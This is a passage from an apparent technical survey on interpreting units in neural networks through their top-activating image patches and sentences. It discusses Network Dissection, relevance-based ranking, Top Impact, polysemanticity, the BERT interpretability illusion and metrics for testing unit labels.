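| First pooling | 19 pixels | 17.8 pixels |
| Second pooling | 67 pixels | 37.4 pixels |
| Third convolution | 99 pixels | 52.1 pixels |
| Fourth convolution | 131 pixels | 60.0 pixels |
| Last pooling | 195 pixels | 72.0 pixels |

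At the last pooling layer, the measured square has about 14% of the area of the theoretical one. An object classifier with the same architecture gave almost identical widths.

Occlusion takes a lot of computing. Different units have different top images, so using ten images for each of 256 units would require about 12.8 million runs. An 11-pixel patch may also have little effect on a unit that responds to a large texture, because most of the texture remains visible. The method averages over a unit's top images, so it gives the typical size of the region that activates the unit, not the exact region in any one photograph.

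### Thresholding the map instead of cropping

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, use the whole activation map instead of only its peak. For each unit $k$, they choose a threshold $T_k$ so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions across the dataset:

$$P(a_k>T_k)=0.005.$$

They enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between its values, with each value anchored at the centre of its receptive field. The pixels that reach the threshold form a mask $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people have labelled as concept $c$, the score is

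$$IoU_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|},$$

the intersection over union for the whole dataset. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, and label it with its best match.

The threshold on activations limits how high the score can go, so a cutoff of 0.04 is not as low as it seems. Suppose a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the unit's mask covers 0.5%. Even if the mask lies entirely within the concept, the score is only 0.5/5, or 0.10. A low score for a common concept may therefore mean that the unit's mask covers only a small part of it.

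The score's main advantage over looking at crops is that it uses more evidence. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 × 13 maps, so 60,000 images from Broden contain about 10 million positions for each unit, and the top 0.5% is roughly 50,000 positions. The score also counts labelled regions where the unit stayed below the threshold, which a display of 15 crops leaves out.

But the method can only use the labels in its dataset. A unit that responds to something Broden doesn't label will score poorly, even if its crops clearly share a feature. For one AlexNet unit, the best match was "crosswalk", while a person described its top images as horizontal lines. In the last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

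Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They mixed the 256 units of that layer with a random rotation, which preserves all the information. The same search through a long list of concepts then found detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the length of the list alone doesn't explain the labels for single units.

Crops and masks are imprecise about location in different ways. A crop of the full receptive field contains everything that could have caused the activation, along with much that didn't. A mask is tighter and follows the shape of the response, but each value in a 13 × 13 map corresponds to a square about 17 pixels wide, so enlarging the map blurs the mask's edges. The pixels that caused the activation may also lie outside the mask, because it marks where the unit was active.

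*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) cuts each image into a grid and runs every piece through the network separately, so nothing outside a piece can contribute to its activation. For each unit, the method keeps the piece that produces the largest total activation. However, the network has to process isolated fragments unlike the images it trained on, and the grid may cut an object in half.

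### Why a transformer crop may miss the cause

In a transformer, attention mixes information from across the image, so a crop around the token with the highest activation shows where the activation occurred but may not include the part of the image that caused it.

The high-norm background tokens that *Vision Transformers Need Registers* describes are the clearest case of an image patch not showing what its token encodes. They made up 2.37% of patch tokens in the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, a classifier given a single high-norm token was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal token, yet a crop around the high-norm token might show only sky. Adding registers, which are extra input tokens, removes the high-norm tokens. But a register has no location in the image, so there is nothing to crop if a unit is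 most active there.

Crops from the last layer of a vision transformer are especially hard to trust. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that patch tokens keep their spatial information in deep layers until the last one, which mixes the tokens so thoroughly that they all hold roughly the same information. After that layer, a single patch token was enough to classify 75.75% of the validation images on average.

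*Beyond Semantics* tests whether a unit's activation at a location reflects the image content there. It enlarges the image slightly and takes two crops, one shifted one patch down and to the right. For a network with a 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. If a unit responds to what is in a patch, its activation should move with that content between crops.

To measure how far the activation moves, the test scales each map to sum to 1 and computes the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the values in one map must move to match the other. It divides this distance by the diagonal of the grid and averages the result over the five images that most activate the feature. The paper uses the score for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a layer learned so that few are active on any one input. The calculation would also work for a unit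 with no negative activations.

The same paper measured how far the last layer's attention moved between the two crops in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In the ViT-B/16 version, attention to ordinary patch tokens moved by an average of 2.5 patches, compared with 5.4 for high-norm tokens. If a unit's activation moves this much after such a small shift, naming the unit after what its crops show would be a mistake.

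### Choosing examples by relevance

The images that activate a unit most may not be the ones where it affects the network's output. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rank images by the unit's relevance to an output, such as the score for "dog".

Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a class score and distributes it backwards through the network. At each step, a unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to a total of $z_j$, it receives

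$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j.$$

For example, if two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 3 and 1, in proportion to their contributions. Concept Relevance Propagation follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen unit, setting the relevance of the layer's other units to zero. Propagating this relevance back to the pixels produces a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to the output through that unit. Relevance Maximization then selects the images where the unit's relevance is highest, measured by either its sum or its maximum.

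In the constructed bedroom classifier, the bed unit has a weight of zero, so its relevance is zero in every photograph. Ranking images by the unit's activation would return pictures of beds, while ranking them by relevance would identify no image in which the unit matters.

The two rankings also differed in real networks. Unit 350 in one layer of VGG-16 was most active on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but most relevant for alligators, limousines and crocodiles. It was the second most relevant unit in its layer for the top image by relevance, an alligator, but ranked 27th for the top image by activation, an ambulance, where it accounted for only 0.8% of the total relevance.

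Unit 361 in a similar network was most active on thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs. But the images where it was most relevant mostly showed writing, which led the researchers to discover watermarks in photographs from several ImageNet classes, including "safe", "whistle" and "can opener". To test the effect of a watermark on a photograph of a safe, they set the 20 units most relevant to it to zero. The watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive.

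Across VGG-16, the sets of images chosen by total activation and total relevance overlapped by less than 30% on average. Some disagreement is unavoidable in early layers, because thousands of images may contain the same simple pattern and the two rankings can pick different ones. Relevance rankings changed less than activation rankings when the researchers switched between the sum and the maximum. This is evidence that relevance rankings are more stable, but they could still misrepresent what the unit does.

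Selecting images by relevance can also show how a unit is used for each class. Unit 457 of VGG-16 contributed most to "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". Its most relevant images for each class showed red berries, red stripes and red combs, which made the colour easier to recognise than in a set of images from mixed classes.

Relevance is still an estimate that depends on the rule for dividing up contributions, and it does not replace an experiment that changes the unit. Selecting images by relevance also leaves out those where the unit is active but has no effect, which matter for judging selectivity. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both the most activating and the most relevant images to see what can excite a unit and how the network uses it.

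### A protocol for displaying patches

A display of patches should make it possible to see how strong the evidence is. These rules cover the main choices:

1. **State the image set, the layer and the score.** Each of them can change which patches appear.
2. **Show only one patch per image.** In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart and their receptive fields are 196 pixels wide, so two adjacent crops share 92% of their width. Without this rule, one photograph could fill several places in the row. Near-identical photographs cause the same problem and should count as one.
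3. **Show the whole image with the patch marked on it.** A crop alone hides the surroundings, but an unmarked photograph draws attention to the wrong things. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, the eye goes to a red spot on a bird's head, while the unit responds to the stripes on its breast. The researchers admit that they were distracted too. Their displays put the full image, the crop, the heatmap and a masked version together, with the mask hiding everything below 40% of the heatmap's highest value.
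4. **Print the activation under each patch.** Nine patches with values from 20 down to 19 are evidence of a consistent response. If the values fall from 20 to 6, the first patch may be an exception.
5. **Add samples from the middle and bottom of the range.** Divide the range from zero to the unit's maximum into equal bands, draw images at random from each band, and report how many images each one contains. Many units are at zero for most images, so a random sample of those needs a row of its own.

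The last rule most affects what a reader can conclude. Suppose a unit has a maximum activation of 20 on a set of 50,000 photographs. The top band, from 16 to 20, might contain 40 photographs, all of beds, while the band from 8 to 12 contains 3,000 photographs of beds, sofas and folded towels. If the row at zero activation also includes several beds, "bed detector" is too strong a name for the unit, even though its top patches all show beds.

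## What top-activating patches can hide

Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs includes 500 with dogs. A unit passes its threshold on 1,000 of the photographs, and 200 of those show dogs. The unit's nine top-activating patches all show dogs, so a researcher labels it a "dog detector".

The label has a precision of 20%, because only 200 of the 1,000 photographs that activate the unit show a dog. Its recall is 40%, because the unit responds to only 200 of the 500 dog photographs. The nine patches don't reveal the 800 activating photographs without a dog or the 300 dog photographs that the unit misses.

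The unit's very highest values do go with dogs. If the researcher had picked nine of the 1,000 photographs at random, the chance that all nine would show dogs is about one in two million. The error is to treat the nine highest-scoring photographs as a sample of everything that activates the unit. If nine randomly chosen photographs had all shown dogs, the researcher could have been 95% confident that the precision was above about 72%. The researcher can't conclude this from nine photographs chosen for their high scores.

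A higher threshold would make the label look better. If only the top nine photographs passed it, precision would be 100%, although recall would fall to 1.8%. But the researcher chose the threshold, and the network's later layers also receive the unit's values below it.

### How much of a unit's effect the top images cover

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on a network comes from the images that activate it most. They set the unit to zero and recorded how the result changed for each image. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $x$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $L(x)$ be its loss. With $c_{-k}$ and $L_{-k}$ for the same quantities after removing unit $k$, the unit's impact on the image is

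$$I_k(x)=\frac12\left(\frac{c(x)-c_{-k}(x)}{\sum_{x'}c(x')}-\frac{L(x)-L_{-k}(x)}{\sum_{x'}L(x')}\right).$$

This averages the unit's effects on accuracy and loss, each as a fraction of the network's total, and is positive if the unit helps. Top Impact is the share of all impact, ignoring signs, that falls on the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations:

$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top }\beta}|I_k(x)|}{\sum_{x}|I_k(x)|}.$$

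If a unit affected every image equally, its Top Impact would equal $\beta$. Oikarinen and Weng removed every channel of ResNet-50 in turn, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and ranking them by the mean of the activation map. The average results were:

| Images included | First convolution | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
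| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

MILAN, a system that writes descriptions of units, uses 15 images for each unit. Each of these images has about nine times the impact of an average image, but there are so few of them that more than 99.7% of the unit's impact falls on other images.

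A label can be right even when the top images account for only a small share of a unit's impact. If a unit responded equally to 2,500 dog photographs among the 50,000 and had no effect on the rest, any 15 of them would account for only 0.6% of its impact, yet "dog" would be the right label. Top Impact measures how much of the impact the top images leave out, but a researcher still has to check whether the images behind the remaining impact look different.

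The measure may also exaggerate how evenly the impact is spread. Zero ablation removes any steady offset, which affects every image. Ignoring the signs lets thousands of tiny changes add up, even if helpful and harmful ones would mostly cancel. The results also come from a single network.

Still, Oikarinen and Weng give examples where images with lower activations do look different. They divided the range of each unit's activations into eight equal bands and plotted which classes appeared in each. Unit 136 in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that described only the top images missed the animals. Unit 140 responded to different kinds of birds in different bands, so "bird" would be a roughly correct label but the name of one species would be wrong.

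Some units also carry information at the bottom of their range. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studied neurons in the monkey visual system, using a computer model of each neuron to screen 1.2 million images. Many neurons had graded responses that depended on both what excited them and what suppressed them. According to the paper, describing such a neuron by its most activating images alone would capture half of the axis along which it operates. Coordinates of a transformer's token vectors can also take large negative values, so it makes sense to show their lowest-scoring images alongside their highest.

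### Several meanings in one unit

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) looked for polysemantic units in a late layer of Inception v3. They ran 130 images from each ImageNet class through the network and took the 100 images that most activated each unit they studied. They then grouped those images by how similar their activations were across all 2,048 units of the layer. If two images activate one unit for unrelated reasons, their activations elsewhere in the layer should differ, so the grouping should separate them.

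The top images of unit 35 formed one group of apples and another of sports scenes. Three more images showed net-like patterns, but the method discarded them because it drops groups with fewer than five images. Unit 16 responded to many kinds of elliptical objects, and its images formed a single group. Most of the units analysed in this layer showed some polysemanticity.

The number of meanings found for a unit depends partly on how finely the method divides its images. Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes. One setting split its images into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, while a looser setting merged them. A person could reasonably count one concept or two, so anyone who calls a unit polysemantic needs to explain how different its meanings are. A unit that responds to apples and sports is a much clearer case of polysemanticity than one that responds to coral and divers.

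A short row of patches can miss a rarer meaning by chance. If 20% of a unit's strong responses are to sports and the rest are to apples, and the two are mixed at random in the ranking, nine patches will show only apples about 13% of the time. If the sports share is 10%, the chance rises to 39%. Showing 100 images makes a miss very unlikely. But when one meaning produces higher activations than another, as with the snow and the dog-like animals of unit 136, a longer row helps only if it includes the lower activations.

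### A shared background

The label "sports" for unit 35 has another problem. When O'Mahony and colleagues examined the direction in the layer that corresponds to the sports images, it seemed to respond most to large green areas such as football and baseball pitches. If so, an empty pitch would activate it and a basketball game in a gym might not. People see sports in these images because they notice the players, who are the subject of the photographs.

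The same confusion could arise with the dog unit if all nine dogs in its top patches are standing on grass. The unit might respond to dogs, to grass, only to the two together, or to a smaller property such as fur. If nearly every lawn in the image set has a dog on it, adding more top patches won't separate these possibilities, because even a unit that responded only to grass would have dogs in its top patches.

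*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses this by adding images that resemble the top ones but activate the unit weakly. It gives both groups to a vision-language model and asks it for concepts present only in the top group. If the weakly activating images include dogs on carpets, "dog" is no longer a good answer, and "grass" becomes more likely. The paper reports that this contrast leads to more specific candidate labels. However, the method can only rule out alternatives for which the image set has suitable examples, so a set with no empty lawns can't show whether the unit activates on grass without a dog.

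### Random directions also produce coherent images

A row of similar images might seem to show that the network has dedicated a unit to their common property. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption by comparing units with random directions. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of a layer's activations for image $x$, the top images of unit $i$ are those with the highest values of its coordinate $\phi_i(x)$. For a random vector $v$, which mixes all the units, the researchers instead chose the images with the highest values of

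$$\phi(x)\cdot v=\sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for single units with those for random directions in the same layer, using images that the networks had not trained on. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared features such as a loop at the lower left or a rounded stroke at the top. The top images for single units shared similar kinds of features. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also looked like meaningful groups. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that a layer's units are no better than random directions for finding out what the layer represents.

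Some coherence is to be expected if the layer gives similar images similar activations. For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$|\phi(x)\cdot v-\phi(x')\cdot v|\le\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert.$$

The scores of two images can't differ by more than the distance between their activations. If one photograph of a dog scores very high in some direction, photographs with nearly the same activations will score high too. The row of top-activating patches may therefore look coherent because the layer groups dogs together, even if the direction has no special connection to dogs.

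This evidence is too weak to show that units are no better than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye and did not score them. Bau and colleagues used a score in their random-rotation test on AlexNet and showed that units can match nameable concepts better than random directions do, even if a person can't tell the difference from a few images.

The advantage of single units also depends on their position in the network. Oikarinen and Weng tested how well short descriptions predicted the activations of units in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In the last block, the average correlation was 0.35 for units inside the block, where a non-linear function acts on each unit separately, but only 0.15 for coordinates of the token vectors passed between blocks. They suggest that the non-linear function tends to align properties with single units, and that the token vectors mostly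 lack this effect. For a token coordinate in particular, a coherent row is weak evidence unless it is clearly more coherent than the rows for random directions in the same layer.

### Labels that change with the image set

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used *Network Dissection* to label the same units of a ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden, so a researcher could easily have chosen either.

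In the layer before the class scores, 123 units had a label from both sets that passed the usual cutoff of 0.04 for intersection over union. The main paper says that 60 of them received very different labels, while the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* gives the number as 69. Either way, about half of the labels depended on which images the researchers used. These are some of the units, with the score of each label:

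| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |

"Tent" and "washer" barely passed the cutoff, so it is unsurprising that other labels replaced them. But the labels also disagree for stronger matches, such as "pool table", which scored 0.193 for unit 446. Ramaswamy and colleagues count "runway" and "airplane" as similar, so they leave unit 435 out of their totals. A stricter count might include it, since runways and airplanes are different things that usually appear in the same photographs.

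The researchers tested whether the labels disagree because the units are polysemantic and each image set brings out a different meaning. Only seven of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels, so the researchers conclude that polysemantic units do not explain the disagreement.

Differences in vocabulary make this check less convincing. ADE20k has the label "autobus" where Pascal has "bus", and "plane" where Pascal has "airplane". Nine of the 69 units have the Pascal label "bus", and all nine score 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20k, as one would expect if ADE20k had no label with that name. Some of these units might respond to buses in both sets, even though their ADE20k scores for "bus" don't show it. This weakens the case against polysemantic units, but it doesn't explain how a unit can match pool tables in one set and horses in the other.

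The images also differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images (about 1,200) but only 0.5% of ADE20k images (about 100), so a dog has many more chances to rank near the top in Pascal for a unit that responds moderately to dogs. ADE20k's bedroom photographs tend to show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room in view.

Concept probes have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained probes for 32 concepts on each image set. The probes worked reasonably well, but the two vectors learned for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the matching vectors were only slightly more alike than random ones.

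Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to those the network trained on. To measure similarity, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on each image set. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data.

*Network Dissection* uses far more evidence than nine patches, and its labels still changed, so we have no reason to expect a name based on nine patches to be more stable.

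### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same kind of instability in a language model. BERT turns a sentence into a vector with 768 coordinates. The researchers searched four text collections, with 624,712 sentences in total, for the sentences that gave the highest values of single coordinates in BERT's final layer.

The top sentences for unit 221 in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In sentences from novels, they described a character taking out an object such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each list looks like good evidence for a label, but no two of the labels are compatible.

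To find out how common this was, annotators looked at lists of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a list showed the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction or a random selection. Two annotators judged each list:

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both saw a pattern | Only one saw a pattern |
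|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for units, which matches what Szegedy and colleagues saw in images. Patterns were far more common in the top sentences than in random selections, so they were not purely imaginary. But at least one annotator also found a pattern in just over half of the random selections, so asking a second person to judge a list independently is an easy precaution. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

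Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes:

- **The collections differ.** A linear classifier could tell from BERT's vectors which collection most sentences came from. The sentences at the far end of a direction in one collection may therefore have little in common with those at the far end in another.
- **Similar sentences have similar vectors.** Where the annotators saw a pattern, the top sentences tended to be near neighbours in the full layer. On a measure of this that runs from 0 to 1, lists with a pattern averaged 0.026 and lists without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are low, so closeness may be only part of the explanation.
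- **People see patterns that aren't there.** Some annotators reported patterns much more readily than others.

Unusual sentences also had a large influence. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places across the layer. One question about a line in a rap song was among the top ten for 56 units. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, so they are not the whole cause. Researchers could check for the same problem with images by counting how many units have the same photograph in their top rows.

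For each unit, the researchers also compared the range of its top ten activations in one collection of sentences with the range in another. Only 38% of these pairs of ranges overlapped. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection activated the unit more strongly than every top sentence from the other. Two displays that look comparable may therefore represent very different levels of activation, and readers can see this only if the values are printed with them.

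BERT's units do carry some meaning, though. The researchers divided each unit's activation range into fifths and tracked how the frequency of particular words changed as activation rose. For 1.9% of unit-word pairs, the frequency rose or fell steadily in all four collections, which is far more than chance would produce. Common words such as "can" and "is" showed this pattern for the most units. Nobody would notice a gradual change in the frequency of "can" from ten sentences, so a unit's top examples can hide a real and consistent property.

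These results are for text, and the researchers suggest looking for similar illusions in images. Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding is the closest equivalent, although it is based on labels from a fixed list instead of people's impressions. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections. For a vision network, this means displaying the top-activating patches from two or three image sets separately and comparing them before choosing a name.

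### When the highlighted region is not the cause

Even a label that holds for several image sets may be based on the wrong part of the image. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found clear examples in DINOv2. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 features from the network, then examined which mattered most for classifying images.

For each ImageNet class, two features tended to dominate. For rabbits, one was active on the rabbit itself, and the other was active everywhere else in the image, but only if the image contained a rabbit. Fel and colleagues call the second kind "Elsewhere" concepts. They respond to more than background, because the same kind of background without the object doesn't activate them.

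A highlighted region can easily mislead people about an "Elsewhere" feature, because attention lets the feature's activation depend on content outside that region. The rabbit feature depends on a rabbit outside the crop, while the crops themselves might show grass, straw and carpet. A person who sees only the crops might call it a texture feature or decide that it has no clear meaning.

It therefore matters whether a display shows or hides the rest of the image. *NeuronEye* (2026) illustrates its features with top-activating patches that mask everything that does not activate the feature, and takes these displays as evidence that many of its features correspond to localised and coherent visual patterns. With an "Elsewhere" feature, this mask would cover the object that the feature depends on. Showing the whole image as well would reveal a rabbit in every photograph, although it still wouldn't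 prove that the rabbit causes the activation.

Fel and colleagues suggest that "Elsewhere" features could make the network more robust, because evidence for a class remains available when something covers part of the object. They also conclude that the region where a feature is most active need not be the region that causes the activation, so interpretability tools should combine location with experiments that change the image. For example, one could cover the rabbit and check whether the activation on the grass disappears.

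### What top patches are good for

Top patches have the advantage of coming from real images the network has processed, so a researcher who finds a dog in one knows that a photograph with a dog activated the unit strongly. Synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate a unit as much as possible, don't show this. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter these synthetic images while keeping its behaviour on ordinary images nearly the same.

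Top patches also suggest hypotheses with little effort, and a person looking at them can notice concepts that the labelled datasets leave out. The top images of unit 35 included both apples and sports scenes. A short row of these images might have misled a researcher, but a longer row showed that the unit responded to both subjects.

The highest activations can also be the easiest to understand. Oikarinen and Weng cite earlier experiments in which people could often make sense of a unit's very highest activations but quickly had more difficulty as the range widened to include lower ones. Strong activations can also matter for particular decisions. Top Impact averages over all kinds of images, but someone asking why a network recognises bedrooms may care most about the images where a bed unit is highly active. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, removing one such unit lowered AlexNet's accuracy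 on bedrooms.

The nine dogs at the start of this section therefore show only that the unit's highest activations in this image set occur on photographs of dogs. That is still a good reason to investigate dogs before cars or waterfalls. To call the unit a dog detector, the researcher would need to know what else activates it and how many dogs it misses.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a vision-language model the 20 images that most activate a unit, with heatmaps of where it is active, and asks whether the unit responds to one visual feature or several. Those images alone could lead the model to judge that a unit like 136 has a single meaning. But the paper also tests how the number of images affects the judgement and checks the approach with a prediction task on held-out images.

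## Testing a unit's proposed meaning on new images

A label such as "bed detector" implies that the unit will respond to new images that contain a bed and stay inactive on those that don't, so the label can be tested on both kinds of image.

### Turning a label into a prediction

A basic test has five steps:

1. Write down the label before running any new images, with rules for borderline cases such as sofa beds, cots and paintings of beds.
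2. Choose the activation above which the unit counts as active, for example 20% of its maximum on the original images.
3. Collect new images with and without the concept. Those without it should include near misses, such as sofas and bedrooms with the bed out of frame.
4. Ask people who can't see the activations to mark which images show the concept.
5. Run the images through the network and compare the activations with the marks.

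Researchers have to choose the label before the test because a label is easy to broaden afterwards to fit the results. A researcher who finds that the unit also responds to sofas may decide that it was a "soft furniture" unit all along. That may be true, but it is a new hypothesis and has to be tested on new images.

Suppose the unit is active on 80% of the photographs with beds and 10% of those without. Its recall is 80%. Its precision, the share of activating photographs that show a bed, also depends on how common beds are. If a share $\pi$ of the photographs show beds, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the rate of activation on the other photographs, then

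$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

The precision is 89% in a test set where half the images show beds, but 14% in a collection where 2% of the photographs do, even though the unit behaves the same way in both. A balanced test set is therefore good for estimating $r$ and $f$, but the precision measured on it doesn't apply to ordinary photographs.

To cover the whole activation range, a researcher can use activation bands again, this time labelling a random sample of new photographs from each band and weighting the results by its size. Here is an example with 10,000 photographs:

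| Activation | Photographs | Beds in the labelled sample | Estimated photographs with beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Middle | 900 | 30% | 270 |
| Below the threshold | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |

About 365 of the 1,000 activating photographs show beds, so the precision is 36.5%. Checking only the high band would have given 95%. The recall is 365 out of 455, or 80%, but this estimate is uncertain. If the sample from the lowest band had 200 photographs, the 1% comes from two photographs of beds, and the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 97%. Collecting photographs of beds directly is a better way to measure recall.

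Ranking measures such as AUC and average precision don't require a threshold. AUC is based on comparing the unit's activations on random pairs of photographs, one with a bed and one without. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each photograph that shows a bed, with the photographs ranked from highest activation to lowest.

### Scores that miss a wrong label

Some of these measures can give a wrong label full marks. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that is active on two images of dogs and one of a cat, but inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct label is "pet":

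| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't tell "pet" from the broader "animal", and recall can't tell it from the narrower "dog" or "cat". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation.)

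They turned this idea into two sanity checks for 18 scores. The missing labels test removes the concept label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many images have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on simulated units and on real ones from vision and language models, and passed a score if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every test.

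Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and one version of the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision did not fall for any unit in the extra labels test. This is a serious problem for a common evaluation in which people look at a unit's top images and judge whether the label fits. They are measuring precision on those images, so the label could be too broad even if everyone approves it.

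When a concept is rare, AUC can stay high for a label that is too narrow. Suppose 20 of 10,000 images show cats, ten of them black, and a unit is equally active on all 20 and inactive on the rest. The label "cat" has an AUC of 1. The label "black cat" still has an AUC of 0.9995, because the other cats make up only ten of the 9,990 images without that label. Average precision falls from 1 for "cat" to 0.5 for "black cat". Oikarinen and colleagues class this form of average precision as borderline because it passed on real units but narrowly failed in simulations, where it did poorly on concepts present in half of the images.

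How researchers sample the images also matters. Correlation passed both tests on a random sample but failed the extra-labels test when half the sampled images were the ones that activated the unit most. Weighting the bands by their size, as in the example with beds, corrects for this kind of oversampling.

Passing is only a minimum requirement for a score. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but its value changes if all of the unit's activations rise by the same amount. No score can expose a label's failures if the test set lacks the images on which the label would fail.

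### Edited image pairs

If beds and pillows nearly always appear together, like the dogs and lawns in the earlier example, editing can show which of the two activates the unit. The researcher removes the pillows from a photograph, leaves everything else alone and compares the unit's activation before and after. With four versions of the same photograph, three possible meanings give different results:

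| Version | Unit responds to beds | Unit responds to pillows | Unit needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed with pillows | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bed without pillows | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pillows on the floor, no bed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each photograph is compared with an edited copy of itself, so a modest number of pairs can be enough to estimate the effect of an edit. If removing the bed from 40 photographs lowers the activation by 7 on average, and the standard deviation of the drop across photographs is 6, the 95% interval for the average drop runs from about 5 to 9.

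Editing a bed out of an image leaves traces, such as smudged texture, that could also affect the unit. A control edit estimates their effect by removing something of similar size, such as a wardrobe. If removing the bed lowers the activation by 7 and removing the wardrobe lowers it by 1, the bed accounts for about 6. Adding beds to rooms that had none tests whether the activation rises, and leaves different traces.

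Edited pairs are the most direct test of whether the concept causes the activation. They also work when the cause lies outside the region where the unit is active, as with the rabbit feature that was active on the grass. But they test only the alternatives the researcher thinks of. A unit that responds to both beds and fire engines would pass every test described here, and discovering its response to fire engines requires a broad sample of ordinary photographs.

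### Concept Induction

A series of studies has tested unit labels on images from web searches. The first, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), examined 29 units and described each with a list of concepts. One unit's list had 15 entries, including chair, ceiling, lamp, floor and window. Almost any photograph of a furnished room would match several of these, so the list predicts very little about which images will activate the unit.

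The main study, by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, gave each unit a single label, sometimes made of two concepts. The researchers trained a ResNet50V2 network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "street", and studied the 64 units in the layer before the class scores. They produced the labels as follows:

1. Run 1,370 images from ADE20K through the network. For each unit, take the images that reach at least 80% of its maximum activation as positive examples, and those at or below 20% as negative examples.
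2. Match the objects that people have marked in these images to a hierarchy of about two million concepts from Wikipedia.
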